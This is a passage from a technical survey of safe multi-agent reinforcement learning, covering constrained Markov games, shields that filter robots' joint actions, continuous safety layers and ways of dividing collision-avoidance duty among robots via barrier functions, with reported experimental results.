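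*On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, supports the counterexamples. It states that strong duality generally requires joint randomisation across the team, and shows that one shared random draw before the episode is enough. When the draw picks everyone's policies together, the team can achieve more than it could with independent random actions, even if all the policies in the draw are deterministic. This advantage disappears if each agent picks its own policy at random separately. At the crossing, two robots with the same random seed could decide before they set off which one will go first, without communicating on the way.

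The same distinction matters when a proof for a potential game covers a mixture of policies saved during training. If every agent loads the same randomly chosen version, the choice acts as a shared coin flip, but if each agent picks a version separately, the policies are independent again and the gap can return.

Agents can also use time as the common signal. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025), agents repeatedly solve the game with the current Lagrange multiplier, simulate the result and adjust the multiplier. The sequence of solutions gives a nonstationary Nash equilibrium of the constrained game, in which the agents keep changing policies on a schedule instead of settling on one. At the crossing, agents could follow such a schedule by taking turns using synchronised clocks, which makes the oscillation a solution. A follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for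 Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, extends the result to agents with their own limits and multipliers.

### Equilibrium under a common limit

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Under a shared limit, each agent's policy also affects which policies the others are allowed to use. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, the agents' policies together satisfy the limits, and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy in a way that keeps them satisfied.

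Such equilibria can be very unequal. Suppose each robot at the crossing earns 1 whenever it goes, and a shared limit caps the collision rate at 4%. If both go 20% of the time, neither can go more often without breaking the limit, so this is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium has the western robot always going and the southern one going 4% of the time. The same holds for any probabilities of going, $p$ and $q$, with $pq=0.04$, so the limit caps the total risk without determining how the robots share it.

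Nash equilibria are also hard to compute. Chen, Ma and Zhou note that finding one in a constrained Markov game is PPAD-complete, so no fast algorithm is known, whereas a correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* adds uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions. The exact problem is intractable, so the paper solves a simplified version and tests it on a grid.

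### From a low average to no violations

Agents that coordinate through a shared coin flip can close the duality gap and still behave dangerously. In the example of Alatur and colleagues, the agents use the coin to choose the costly joint action half the time, which meets the limit of 0.5. If that cost stood for a crash, the team would crash in half of its episodes and still be within the limit.

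Under stricter formulations, safe episodes can't make up for unsafe ones. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) studies games in which the accumulated cost must stay within budget throughout every possible run. Merely finding policies that satisfy this constraint is NP-hard, even in two-player zero-sum games. No fast exact algorithm therefore exists unless P = NP, but McMahan gives a fast approximate one.

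Zhang and colleagues pursue the same goal for robots with a learning method called Def-MARL. They define a function $h_i$ that is positive whenever robot $i$ is unsafe, for example because it is too close to another robot, and require

$$h_i\le 0\quad\text{for every robot and every step}$$

Enforcing this with the Lagrangian method by setting the cost limit to zero makes training unstable. The measured cost is never negative, so every violation during exploration raises the multiplier and nothing later lowers it. As the multiplier grows, so do the policy updates.

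Def-MARL uses a budget for the task instead of a price on danger. The budget $z$ is the largest total task cost, such as time or distance from the goals, that the team may incur:

1. During training, the algorithm gives the policies randomly chosen budgets. For each one, it minimises whichever is larger, the worst safety violation or the amount by which the task cost exceeds $z$.
2. At each step, $z$ falls by the task cost just incurred, so the policy always knows what is left.
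3. After training, each robot searches for the smallest budget at which its own learned estimate predicts no violation, and acts on that budget.

A larger budget lets the robots concentrate on safety instead of hurrying. Mathematically, the budget version has the same solution as the original constrained problem, so it avoids the duality gap, but learning can still end in a poor solution. In theory, robots that are communicating with each other should all adopt the largest budget any of them needs, though skipping this step made little difference in the experiments.

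In six simulated tasks with three agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe throughout. If 2% of agents become unsafe, up to 6% of three-agent runs could contain a violation. The violations come largely from errors in the learned safety estimates, which a margin in step 3 can offset. In one task, the share of safe agents rose from 93.4% with no margin to 100% with the largest one, while the task cost rose from 0.102 to 0.127. Policies trained with eight agents kept 99.5% of agents safe in a team of 512 at the same density.

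Zhang and colleagues then flew three small drones through a narrow corridor from 16 starting arrangements. With Def-MARL, the drones learned to pass one at a time, and all 16 runs succeeded without a safety violation. A conventional planner that controlled each drone separately succeeded in 10 runs. A central planner succeeded in none, mostly because it sent one drone to the goals and left the others behind. The Def-MARL result is encouraging, but 16 successes in 16 runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17% at the 95% confidence level.

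## Shields that check joint actions

Def-MARL's remaining violations came largely from errors in what the robots had learned about danger. A shield avoids these errors because a program computes the safe joint actions before training starts. The robots then learn as usual, but from the first episode the shield replaces any unsafe joint action before they carry it out.

### From a safety rule to a list of actions

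Building a shield requires a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment. The rule usually states that something must never happen. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The model needs to include only the details that matter for the rule.

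Their small example has two robots in a corridor of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay, and the model records only the distance between them. The rule forbids the robots from sharing a cell. When they are next to each other, it also forbids three joint actions, including the one in which they swap places. The construction then goes as follows:

1. The program combines the rule and the model, and marks every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
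2. It also marks any state in which every joint action could lead to an unsafe state.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more unsafe states.
4. For each remaining state, it lists the joint actions that cannot lead to an unsafe one.

When the robots are two cells apart, the rule itself doesn't forbid any joint action. But if both move towards each other, they land in the same cell, so step 4 leaves that joint action off the list. Step 2 identifies states where the robots haven't collided yet but can no longer avoid it.

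### One shielded step at the crossing

Suppose both robots at the crossing want to go.

1. The western robot proposes Go and so does the southern one.
2. The shield looks up the current state. Its list contains the three safe joint actions, and (Go, Go) is not among them.
3. The shield looks for a listed joint action that changes as few robots' actions as possible. (Wait, Wait) would change two, while (Go, Wait) and (Wait, Go) would each change one. Suppose it picks (Go, Wait).
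4. The western robot crosses and the southern one waits. Both receive the ordinary reward for what happened, and the southern robot also receives a penalty because the shield changed its action.

The southern robot's learning algorithm needs data showing both that the robot waited and that it had proposed an unsafe action. The method in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) therefore stores two records. The real one contains Wait, the reward of −1 for an ordinary step and the resulting state. The artificial one contains Go, a reward of −11 and the same resulting state. Without it, the robot would learn nothing about Go in that situation.

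A shield can also remove unsafe actions from the robots' options before they choose. For joint actions, this works only if the robots choose together or each has its own list of permitted actions.

### One shield, one per region or one per robot

A centralised shield checks the whole team's joint action. A factored shield uses several shields, each covering one region of the map. A decentralised shield gives each robot its own list of permitted actions. A contract-based shield also uses separate lists, but derives them from guarantees the robots make to one another.

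| Shield | Needed in advance | Communication while running | Growth of computation | Safe joint actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Rule and model | All proposed actions, at every step | Exponential in the number of robots | None, if the model is exact |
| Factored | Also a division into regions | Proposed actions within each region, and requests to cross borders | Exponential in the number of robots allowed in one region | Some moves across borders |
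| Decentralised | A centralised shield, and a description of the state that every robot can work out alone | None | Linear in the size of the centralised shield, which is itself exponential | Those that don't fit into separate lists |
| Contract-based | Rule, model and candidate promises | None within an episode, if each robot can work out its own list | Exponential in the number of robots, for every candidate contract | Those outside the current contract |

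ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the centralised shield on four small grid maps with two robots. After training, unshielded robots still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map, while shielded robots never collided. The shield also shortened routes on three of the maps. The program that builds the centralised shield could not produce one for more than two robots on these maps.

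The factored version divides each map into blocks of three by three cells, each with its own shield. To cross a border, a robot needs permission from one shield to leave and from the other to join. If either refuses, the robot stays where it is. Because the crossing may be refused, the shield the robot is leaving treats its cell as still occupied. This prevents another robot from following directly behind it across the border, although doing so may be safe.

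ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that robots with factored shields took slightly longer than robots with the centralised shield on all four maps. On one map, their average reward was 38, compared with 74 for robots with the centralised shield. However, four agents with factored shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes in two navigation tasks. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, though they also earned more reward in the second task. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* replaces fixed regions with shields that split and merge as the agents move, partly to avoid excessive caution.

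### Giving one robot right of way

Melcer and colleagues remove the need for communication by turning a centralised shield into a list of allowed actions for each robot. For every state, their algorithm starts with a single safe joint action and tests further actions one at a time, adding each only if every resulting combination is safe.

At the crossing, the algorithm might start with (Wait, Wait). Adding Go for the western robot creates (Go, Wait), which is safe. Adding Go for the southern robot would then create (Go, Go), which is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects it. The western robot now has right of way, and the lists keep two of the three safe joint actions. The southern robot can cross only after the western one has gone, so it waits forever if the western robot never moves.

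Each robot must also be able to track the shield's state without knowing what the others did. If two joint actions look the same afterwards but require different precautions at the next step, the algorithm may have to reject one of them. All the robots therefore need a common description of the situation, such as their relative positions.

Giving each robot a separate list of allowed actions ruled out few additional joint actions on average. For two robots with five actions each, the centralised shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions in an average state, and the decentralised one allowed 22.07. But robots that are far apart need no restrictions, so the losses occur mostly where the robots compete for space.

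In grid tests, robots never collided with either shield in place. Without a shield, they collided 12.3 times per 100 episodes on one map with fixed starting positions, but never on two others. Melcer and colleagues consider the returns comparable, which is true of most maps. With random starting positions, however, the decentralised shield's average return on one map was 73.1, against 78.1 for the centralised one, and the standard errors were small enough to suggest that the decentralised shield does lower the return there.

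By contrast, the decentralised shield did better than the centralised one in a task where two particles had momentum and saw only their relative positions. From random starts, the average return was 80.5 with the decentralised shield, 70.8 with the centralised one and 33.2 without a shield. Having fewer options may have made it easier for the agents to coordinate. The unshielded agents broke the safety rule 115.7 times per 100 episodes.

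### Shields built from promises

In 2026, Adalat and colleagues developed a contract-based shield in which each agent makes a promise about its own behaviour over time. Together, the promises must imply the team's safety rule. Each agent may assume that all the others keep their promises, which can make more of its own actions safe.

One task has two holders and a runner. Each holder can keep a door open by standing on a plate, and the runner must pass through both doors to reach the goal. Until it gets there, the runner must always have a way back. If the holders might leave at any time, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors. The contract requires each holder to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, and it requires the runner to obey the return-route rule. The runner's shield can then let it through.

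Such promises could easily become circular. If each robot keeps its promise only because the other does, this doesn't prove that either will. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* avoids the problem by putting the agents in a fixed order and letting each rely only on agents earlier in the order. Adalat and colleagues allow mutual reliance but check the whole contract at once:

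1. The program adds to each state a record of whether every promise still holds.
2. It removes all states in which any promise has been broken.
3. It removes any state in which it cannot give every agent a non-empty list of actions such that all combinations lead to states it has kept.
4. It repeats step 3 until there is nothing left to remove. The contract passes if the starting state remains and the promises imply the team's rule.

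All promises hold at the start, and whenever they all hold at one step, the lists ensure that they hold at the next. No promise has to be proved before the others. No agent has to rely on another's learned policy, because each agent's shield enforces that agent's promise.

At the crossing, one contract could have the southern robot wait for the western one, and another could reverse the roles. Each would still allow only two of the three safe joint actions, so contracts have the same limitation as separate lists. But the designer can prepare several contracts and let training find the one with the highest return. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team can reach its best possible safe return if at least one approved contract permits the necessary policy. That policy can be deterministic because their tasks are cooperative and fully observed, and the safety rule forbids violations outright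 rather than limiting their average cost.

During training, a selection algorithm tries each approved contract for a block of five or ten episodes and records the team's return. It then favours contracts with high recent returns, with some preference for those it has tried less often. It changes contracts only between episodes, so every episode runs under a contract that has passed the check.

The experiments covered six tasks with two or three learning agents and three training runs per method. In the three tasks where ordinary separate lists could enforce the rule, contracts earned more reward than the lists and came close to a shielded team under central control. Contracts could also enforce the rule in a warehouse task and a routing task, where no ordinary separate lists could. The paper reports reward only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

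The search checked up to 12,001 candidate contracts per task, and between 1 and 390 passed. Only one passed in the holder-and-runner task, so there were no alternatives to choose from. Only the rule for a line of cars, which limited the gaps between them, directly concerned collisions. The rule for trains in Flatland banned deadlock, which shows that a shield can prevent deadlock if the designer includes that ban in the rule.

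### Correcting continuous actions

A list of permitted actions doesn't work for robots that can choose any acceleration within a range. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, instead use a safety layer that looks for the smallest correction to the joint action. A small neural network first learns from random movements how each robot's acceleration affects the danger of each possible collision. At every step, the layer then solves

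$$\min_{a,\epsilon}\ \lVert a-\pi(x)\rVert^2+\rho\sum_j\epsilon_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c_j(x)+g_j(x)^\top a\le C_j+\epsilon_j,\qquad \epsilon_j\ge 0$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the joint action the policies propose in state $x$, and $a$ is the corrected one. For each collision $j$, $c_j$ is the current danger, $g_j$ is the network's estimate of how the action changes that danger, and $C_j$ is the limit. The constraints are soft because the layer may exceed a limit by $\epsilon_j$, but $\rho$, set to 1,000 in the paper, heavily penalizes doing so.

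Soft constraints matter when the limits conflict. Suppose a robot has to accelerate by at least 1 to escape the robot behind it and by at most 0.5 to avoid the one in front, and the other two robots can't help. Its policy outputs −1. With hard constraints there is no solution, so the layer doesn't intervene, and the robot misses the first requirement by 2. With soft constraints, the layer changes the acceleration to 0.5, and the robot misses that requirement by 0.5.

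Sheebaelhamd and colleagues trained three agents for 8,000 episodes, with ten runs per method and 100 test episodes per run. Under normal conditions, neither version of the layer allowed any collisions. They then made the task harder by starting the agents in unsafe positions or randomly disturbing their movements.

| Condition | Safety layer | Collisions in training | Collisions in testing | Average reward in training |
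|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe start | None | 174,267 | 1,387 | −94 |
| Unsafe start | Hard constraints | 27,210 | 137 | −84 |
| Unsafe start | Soft constraints | 3,977 | 53 | −136 |
| Disturbance | None | 194,844 | 1,500 | −92 |
| Disturbance | Hard constraints | 112,190 | 678 | −90 |
| Disturbance | Soft constraints | 3,899 | 41 | −87 |

Soft constraints prevented about 98% of training collisions in both conditions. With disturbances, the hard constraints had no solution at some point in 56.7% of episodes, which explains much of the difference. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues conclude that the layer does not impair learning, but the soft version earned clearly less reward than the other two after unsafe starts.

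The layer protects agents less well than a shield built from an exact model. It checks only one step ahead, so it can allow an action that leads to a state where a collision is unavoidable. The published algorithm also adds random exploration after the correction, so the agents don't carry out the exact action the layer checked. Like the layer, filters based on barrier functions solve an optimisation problem at each step, but they can provide a formal safety guarantee.

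### Whose action to change

Changing as few robots' actions as possible is not always fair. The rule leaves a tie at the crossing, and it can also penalize the wrong robot. In the corridor example of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, one robot stays put while the other drives into it from the right. Their shield stops the moving robot and gives it a penalty of 1. But moving the stationary robot one cell to the left would also avoid the collision and change only one action. The rule would therefore allow the shield to penalize the robot that was standing still.

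The safety layer for continuous actions tends to divide the correction among agents because it minimizes the sum of squared changes to their actions. If two robots must brake by a total of 1 and respond equally well, braking by 0.5 each gives a sum of 0.5, while having one robot do all the braking gives 1. An equal split could be a poor choice if one robot carries a fragile load.

Garg and colleagues describe another approach, in which each robot has a backup policy, such as braking, and switches to it only when the robot would otherwise be unsafe. The whole team doesn't have to stop when one robot is in danger, but a central computer still has to decide which robots to switch.

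The way a shield breaks ties also affects what the robots learn. Suppose a robot at the crossing earns 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting, and loses 0.5 if the shield overrides it. If the shield breaks ties at random, proposing Go against a partner that always proposes Go earns

$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-0.5)=0.25$$

This is better than waiting, so both robots learn to propose Go every time. If the shield always overrides the southern robot instead, that robot learns to wait.

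### Relying on the shield

With random tie-breaking, the two robots never collide and each crosses half the time, because the shield provides a shared random choice that independent policies lack. If someone switched the shield off, the robots would collide at every encounter. With fixed priority, they would remain safe without the shield because the southern robot has learned to wait. Random tie-breaking is therefore fairer, but it makes the robots more dependent on the shield.

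A larger penalty for being overridden reduces the robots' dependence on the shield but may not eliminate it. If an overridden robot loses 3, then in one equilibrium each robot proposes Go half the time, so without the shield they would collide in 25% of encounters. A shield that removes unsafe options in advance gives the robots even less information, because they never propose an unsafe action and so are never penalized for one.

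The published experiments give little evidence of how strongly trained agents depend on the shield. Melcer and colleagues used the same shield in training and testing, so their result of zero collisions is for the policies and the shield combined. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding a reward signal that depends on their safety layer's interventions, so that the agents might eventually manage without it. A direct test would be to switch the shield off after training and count the collisions. Dependence matters less if the shield is always running, but a centralised shield can fail whenever communication does.

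### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee applies to the real robots only if the model includes everything they might do, and also covers any person or vehicle that the shield doesn't control. For example, if a robot in the model always leaves its cell when it drives forward, the shield may allow the robot behind to move into that cell at the same time. The two may then collide if the first robot's wheels slip and it stays put. The shield must also have the correct current state, the robots must carry out the actions it sends, and the episode must start in a state from which safety is still possible.

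Such models are hard to get right. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions with subtle but serious bugs before arriving at accurate ones. Even for two robots on a grid, the program's initial shield had 71,130 states before they removed duplicates and unreachable states, and the version with momentum had 170,348. A coarser model is easier to handle, but Garg and colleagues note that it can make the shield overly cautious.

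Two later papers reduce what the designer has to provide. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends decentralised shields to agents that observe different things. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, covers cases where neither a model nor a safety rule is available and the shield has to be learned. The designer no longer has to write the model by hand, but learning errors can again affect safety.

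## Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

Two robots drive towards each other along a line and must stay a minimum distance apart. They start with 2 metres to spare. Suppose a rule limits their closing speed, in metres per second, to the number of metres they have to spare. Their speeds may then add up to at most 2 metres per second at first, and the limit falls as the spare distance shrinks. Even if the robots always close as fast as the rule allows, they have 0.74 metres to spare after one second and 0.10 after three, and the spare distance never reaches zero.

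The spare gap is a simple example of a barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative when the state is safe and whose permitted rate of fall keeps the system safe. If $h(x)$ is the barrier function in state $x$ and $\dot h$ is its rate of change under the joint action $u$, the rule is

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The constant $\alpha$, which is 1 per second in the example, sets how fast $h$ may fall. When $h$ reaches zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so $h$ can fall no further. A safety filter applies the rule at every step by finding the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. It works directly with continuous speeds and accelerations, unlike a shield that looks up a list of safe joint actions.

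The gap alone is a valid barrier function only if the robots can change speed instantly. Robots with momentum may be unable to brake as hard as the rule requires, so their barrier function has to include speed. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) calculates how close a pair would come if both moved to stay as far apart as possible, and subtracts the required distance. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the smallest distance there would be between two cars in the next second if both held their speed and heading.

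### Splitting the limit

A computer that controls both robots can check the joint inequality directly, but robots that choose their speeds separately each need their own limit. An equal split caps each at 1 metre per second, which needlessly rules out one driving at 1.8 while the other drives at 0.2. But if each robot is allowed 1.4, they can close at 2.8, which exceeds the joint limit of 2.

Robots can break the rule without colliding. If both kept using 70% of the gap and adjusted their speeds continuously, they would never touch. But if they adjust only once per second, a closing speed of 2.8 metres per second uses up the 2 metres in about 0.7 seconds, before either robot can react. A closing speed of 2 metres per second, which the rule permits, leaves just enough time.

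To write the split in general, let $F(x)$ be the rate at which $h$ would change if no agent acted, and let $G_i(x)u_i$ be the contribution of agent $i$'s action. The joint rule for $N$ agents is

$$F(x)+\sum_i G_i(x)u_i+\alpha h(x)\ \ge\ 0$$

Cosner and colleagues divide it into one inequality per agent:

$$G_i(x)u_i+\frac{1}{N}\big(F(x)+\alpha h(x)\big)\ \ge\ \gamma_i,\qquad \sum_i\gamma_i\ge 0$$

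Adding these inequalities gives the joint rule, so the agents are safe if each satisfies its own. Each agent's inequality is its avoidance share, and a positive $\gamma_i$ makes the share stricter. For the two robots, each share reduces to a speed limit of $1-\gamma_i$. Setting $\gamma_i$ to −0.8 for one robot and 0.8 for the other gives limits of 1.8 and 0.2, and a robot with a value above 1 has to back away.

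A robot that can't count on any help from the other must take on the whole duty to avoid a collision. If the other robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, the first may drive at no more than 0.5. When both robots limit their speed this way, they approach each other at no more than 1 metre per second, half of what the joint rule permits.

### Tighter limits for the robot at greater risk

Equal shares ignore the rest of the traffic. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2023), in *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation*, give the tighter limit in each pair to the robot that faces more danger from all sides:

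1. For every pair, the robots calculate how close their current motion comes to breaking the barrier rule. They allow for random disturbances by averaging over the worst few per cent of outcomes.
2. They add a constant that keeps every value positive. Robot $i$'s risk, $R_i$, is the sum of its values with all the other robots.
3. In a pair, robot $i$ receives the fraction $R_j/(R_i+R_j)$ of the joint limit.

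With risks of 3 and 1 and a joint limit of 2 metres per second, the robot in more danger may drive at up to 0.5 metres per second and the other at up to 1.5. The two fractions always add up to 1, so the pair keeps to the joint limit at the chosen confidence level. If the constant added to both risks were 100, they would become 103 and 101, and the two robots' limits would be almost equal.

The robots need the same information about the traffic, though they don't need to communicate. Suppose the robot with risk 3 is in danger because a third robot, which it hasn't noticed, is close behind it. It believes that both risks are 1 and takes a limit of 1.0. The other robot has seen all three robots and takes 1.5, so together they may exceed the joint limit by 0.5.

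A fraction of the limit also means something different when a pair has to move apart. If they must separate at 1 metre per second or more, a robot with three quarters of the limit must do three quarters of the retreating. Cosner and colleagues chose to add $\gamma_i$ instead of multiplying by a fraction partly so that their method would also work when the agents are already moving unsafely.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated vehicles at a merge, two on the ramp and one on the main road. In 50 trials, no pair came closer than the required 5 metres. In a second task, six robots had to swap places. With risk-based shares they finished in 402 seconds, compared with 617 under a central controller that made the smallest total correction at each step. They took only 4.7% less time than with fixed equal shares. The two robots in the middle of the crowd received tight limits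 and waited while the others moved round them, whereas with equal shares they tried to push their way out. Lyu and colleagues report a single time for each method, so this small difference is weak evidence that risk-based shares are faster than equal ones.

### Limits learned from drivers

A car can't assign a share of the duty to the human driver next to it, but it can learn what drivers usually do. Cosner and colleagues trained a network on recorded traffic in Boston. The network takes a map image and the relative state of two vehicles, and outputs a value of $\gamma_i$ for one of them.

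The recordings do not show whether a driver slowed down for safety or for some other reason. The method therefore looks for the tightest limits that the recorded drivers obeyed. If drivers in a given position never approached faster than 0.6 metres per second, it sets the limit near 0.6. The learned shares look sensible. A following car has a heavier duty than the car in front, and a car waiting at a junction has a heavy duty towards crossing traffic.

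They then used the learned shares to filter a simulated driver that accelerated more than it should, in 120 scenarios of ten seconds each.

| Rule | Recorded human actions that break it | Safety violations in simulation | Time off the road | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 43.99% | 0.833% | 1.48% | 290.21 |
| Equal split | 8.13% | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309.21 |
| Learned | 9.51% | 0.833% | 0.54% | 307.84 |

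The learned rule was as safe as the worst-case rule and let the car travel almost as far as the equal split. But 0.833% of 120 scenarios is one scenario and 2.50% is three, so the safety comparison probably depends on a difference of two scenarios. The difference in distance traveled between the worst-case rule and the other two is more informative.

The safety proof requires the $\gamma_i$ values to sum to at least zero, but training only penalises the network when they don't, so even two cars with the same network could leave part of the duty uncovered. A human driver hasn't agreed to any share. If the car takes a limit of 1.5 because Boston drivers in that position usually keep to 0.5, and this driver approaches at 1.2, the pair closes at 2.7 rather than the expected 2.0. Cosner and colleagues propose comparing shares between regions, which would show how widely such habits apply.

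### How much each driver gives up

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, measure something different, namely how far each agent departs from what it wanted to do. They model the agents as if one filter chose all their actions by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\lVert u_i-u_i^{\text{des}}\rVert^2$$

subject to the joint barrier rule. Here $u_i^{\text{des}}$ is agent $i$'s desired action, and an agent with a higher weight $w_i$ gives way less. (The full version adds small terms that keep the solution unique and let the agents miss the safety rule slightly.) Suppose both robots on the line want to drive at 1.4 metres per second, so that they have to lose 0.8 between them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first slows by 0.16 and the second by 0.64. A pair that wants 1.8 and 0.2 already obeys the joint limit, so neither has to slow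 down, whatever the weights.

The method learns the weights by adjusting them until the filter's output resembles what people did. This depends on a guess about what they wanted. If the guess is wrong, a driver who slows down to look for a parking space may seem considerate.

One set of responsibility weights can't describe a junction where either driver might go first. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) therefore trains a model that outputs a probability distribution over weights. In a synthetic corridor task, each of two agents had a 50% chance of being the one that had to do most of the yielding, and the model recovered both possibilities.

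For a test on real traffic, they used five minutes of recordings from one junction and assumed that every driver wanted to reach 10 metres per second. Nobody can observe the true weights, so they checked how well the model predicted the cars' positions over the next second. Its average error was between 0.18 and 0.22 metres, depending on the restrictions on the weights. The error was 0.41 metres for a model that assumed all drivers did what they wanted, and 0.14 metres for a network that predicted actions directly. The two versions of the model with the smallest errors had learned to give every car the same weight in every scene. Most of the recorded cars were driving at a nearly constant speed, so a model could predict their positions well without learning who gives way.

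Using such a distribution to control cars would bring back the problem of separate coins. If two cars in the corridor each draw from the 50–50 distribution, half the time they draw different answers about which one yields. In a quarter of encounters, each draws the answer that the other yields. The robots with a desired speed of 1.4 metres per second would then each slow by only 0.16 and approach each other at 2.48 metres per second.

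### Auctioning the duty

The method in Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, gives the entire duty to one robot in each pair. When two robots are near each other and on course for a close pass, they exchange bids. A robot's bid is the square of the smallest change to its own acceleration that would satisfy the pair's barrier rule, or infinite if that change is beyond its physical limits. The lower bidder takes the duty unless it already has its maximum number of duties. Every such pair must have at least one responsible robot, and if neither can make a feasible bid, both enforce the rule until one can.

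A robot that is already turning away needs a smaller correction, so it tends to get the duty to avoid the collision. Assigning the duty this way keeps the total correction small and gives each robot fewer constraints to satisfy at once. But a lost message could lead each robot to leave the correction to the other, and they could collide. If both robots make the correction, they only waste effort.

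The winner also has to assume something about the loser's acceleration. In Autenrieb and Spiller's basic filter, robots that can communicate assume that both accelerate away equally hard. After an auction, the loser doesn't have to do this. If the winner still assumes it will, the pair may get only half of the acceleration it needs. The winner can avoid this by using the loser's actual planned acceleration, provided the loser keeps to that plan.

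Autenrieb and Spiller illustrate the method with simulations of 3, 8 and 20 robots in a square 6 metres wide, but they don't report collision rates or compare it with any other method. The experiments therefore don't show how much the auction helps.

| Way of setting shares | What each robot needs to know | What can go wrong if robots disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | The pair's state | They measure the gap differently or use different values of $\alpha$ |
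| Risk | Everyone's position and velocity, and the size of disturbances | Their limits add up to more than the joint limit |
| Limits learned from driving | A map image and the pair's state | The other driver takes less of the duty than drivers in the training data |
| Learned deviation weights | Recent motion of nearby vehicles and what each driver wants | Both expect the other to give way |
| Auction | Nearby robots' states and bids | Both believe that the other has the duty |

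### Safe with each neighbour, unsafe with both

A robot with several neighbours has to satisfy a separate inequality for each. If the robots can stop instantly and have split every limit equally, standing still is always permitted, but uneven shares can rule it out. Suppose a robot in an aisle has a neighbour on either side, and its shares require it to back away from each at 0.2 metres per second. Backing away from one means approaching the other, so no action is permitted.

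Vehicles that can't stop may be unable to avoid a conflict even if they cooperate perfectly. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis that had to keep flying at 60 knots or more and could only turn slowly. At the start, any two of them could have avoided a conflict if the third hadn't been there. All three tried to keep clear, but they came closer than the safety distance. Researchers call such a state a leaky corner. Finding all these states exactly would require analyzing all three vehicles together, and the computation quickly becomes intractable as vehicles are added.

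There are several partial remedies. Cosner and colleagues use soft constraints, as does the safety layer for continuous actions. Lyu and colleagues suggest adjusting the permitted rate of fall, $\alpha$, together with the action, or adding a constraint designed to keep the problem solvable. An auction leaves each robot with fewer constraints, but a robot that wins two duties may still be unable to fulfil both.

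### Learning to stay out of conflicts

Choi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to keep robots away from these conflicts and a filter to handle the encounters that remain. They first calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which a robot can stay safe from another whatever the other does. For their small drones, the range is 1 metre and the required separation is 0.5 metres.

If at most one neighbour is inside the conflict range, the robot can coordinate with that neighbour while the others keep clear of the robot, whatever it does. This resembles the earlier scheme in which no vehicle has to avoid more than one other, but here the robots must learn to create that situation. The argument covers only one robot's surroundings at a time. Its neighbours' manoeuvres can still interfere with one another, so the formal guarantee applies only to pairs.

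At each step, the three layers work as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action from the relative positions, speeds and goals of nearby robots.
2. The robot picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, which is the most urgent danger.
3. The filter finds the smallest joint change to the pair's proposed actions that satisfies the barrier rule. Both robots solve the same problem, and each carries out its own part.

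Here the proposed actions determine how the duty is divided. Two robots on the line that each propose 1.4 metres per second both slow by 0.4, while a pair that proposes 1.8 and 0.2 keeps those speeds. But the choice in step 2 need not be mutual. If the first robot picks the second while the second picks a third, the first may slow to 1.0, relying on a correction that the second never makes. The pair would then close at 2.4 metres per second. The learned policy has to make such situations rare.

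For the first half of training, the robots learn the task without the filter. The filter then switches on with a required separation that grows gradually from zero, because a strict filter from the start would prevent much of the exploration. The policy receives a penalty when more than one neighbour is inside the conflict range, rather than for a safety violation as such. The penalty increases with how deep the neighbours are inside that range and how fast they approach.

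Choi and colleagues compared nine ways of training the drones, testing each for 100 episodes in every setting. The filter was on during all the tests and prevented every violation except in episodes that started in an unsafe state, so differences in training affected efficiency but not safety. With six drones and three waypoints each, a policy trained without the filter reached 2.11 waypoints on average. Training with the filter and the gradual schedule raised this to 2.33, and adding the conflict penalty raised it to 2.42. Conflicts, in which several neighbours were inside the range at once, fell from 21.9% to 16.9% and then 15.1%. But in the setting that copied the hardware test, the version without the conflict penalty did slightly better, reaching 2.78 waypoints against 2.71. Penalising the drones whenever the filter changed their actions reduced conflicts far more, to 6.9% with six drones,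 but those drones reached only 1.74 waypoints.

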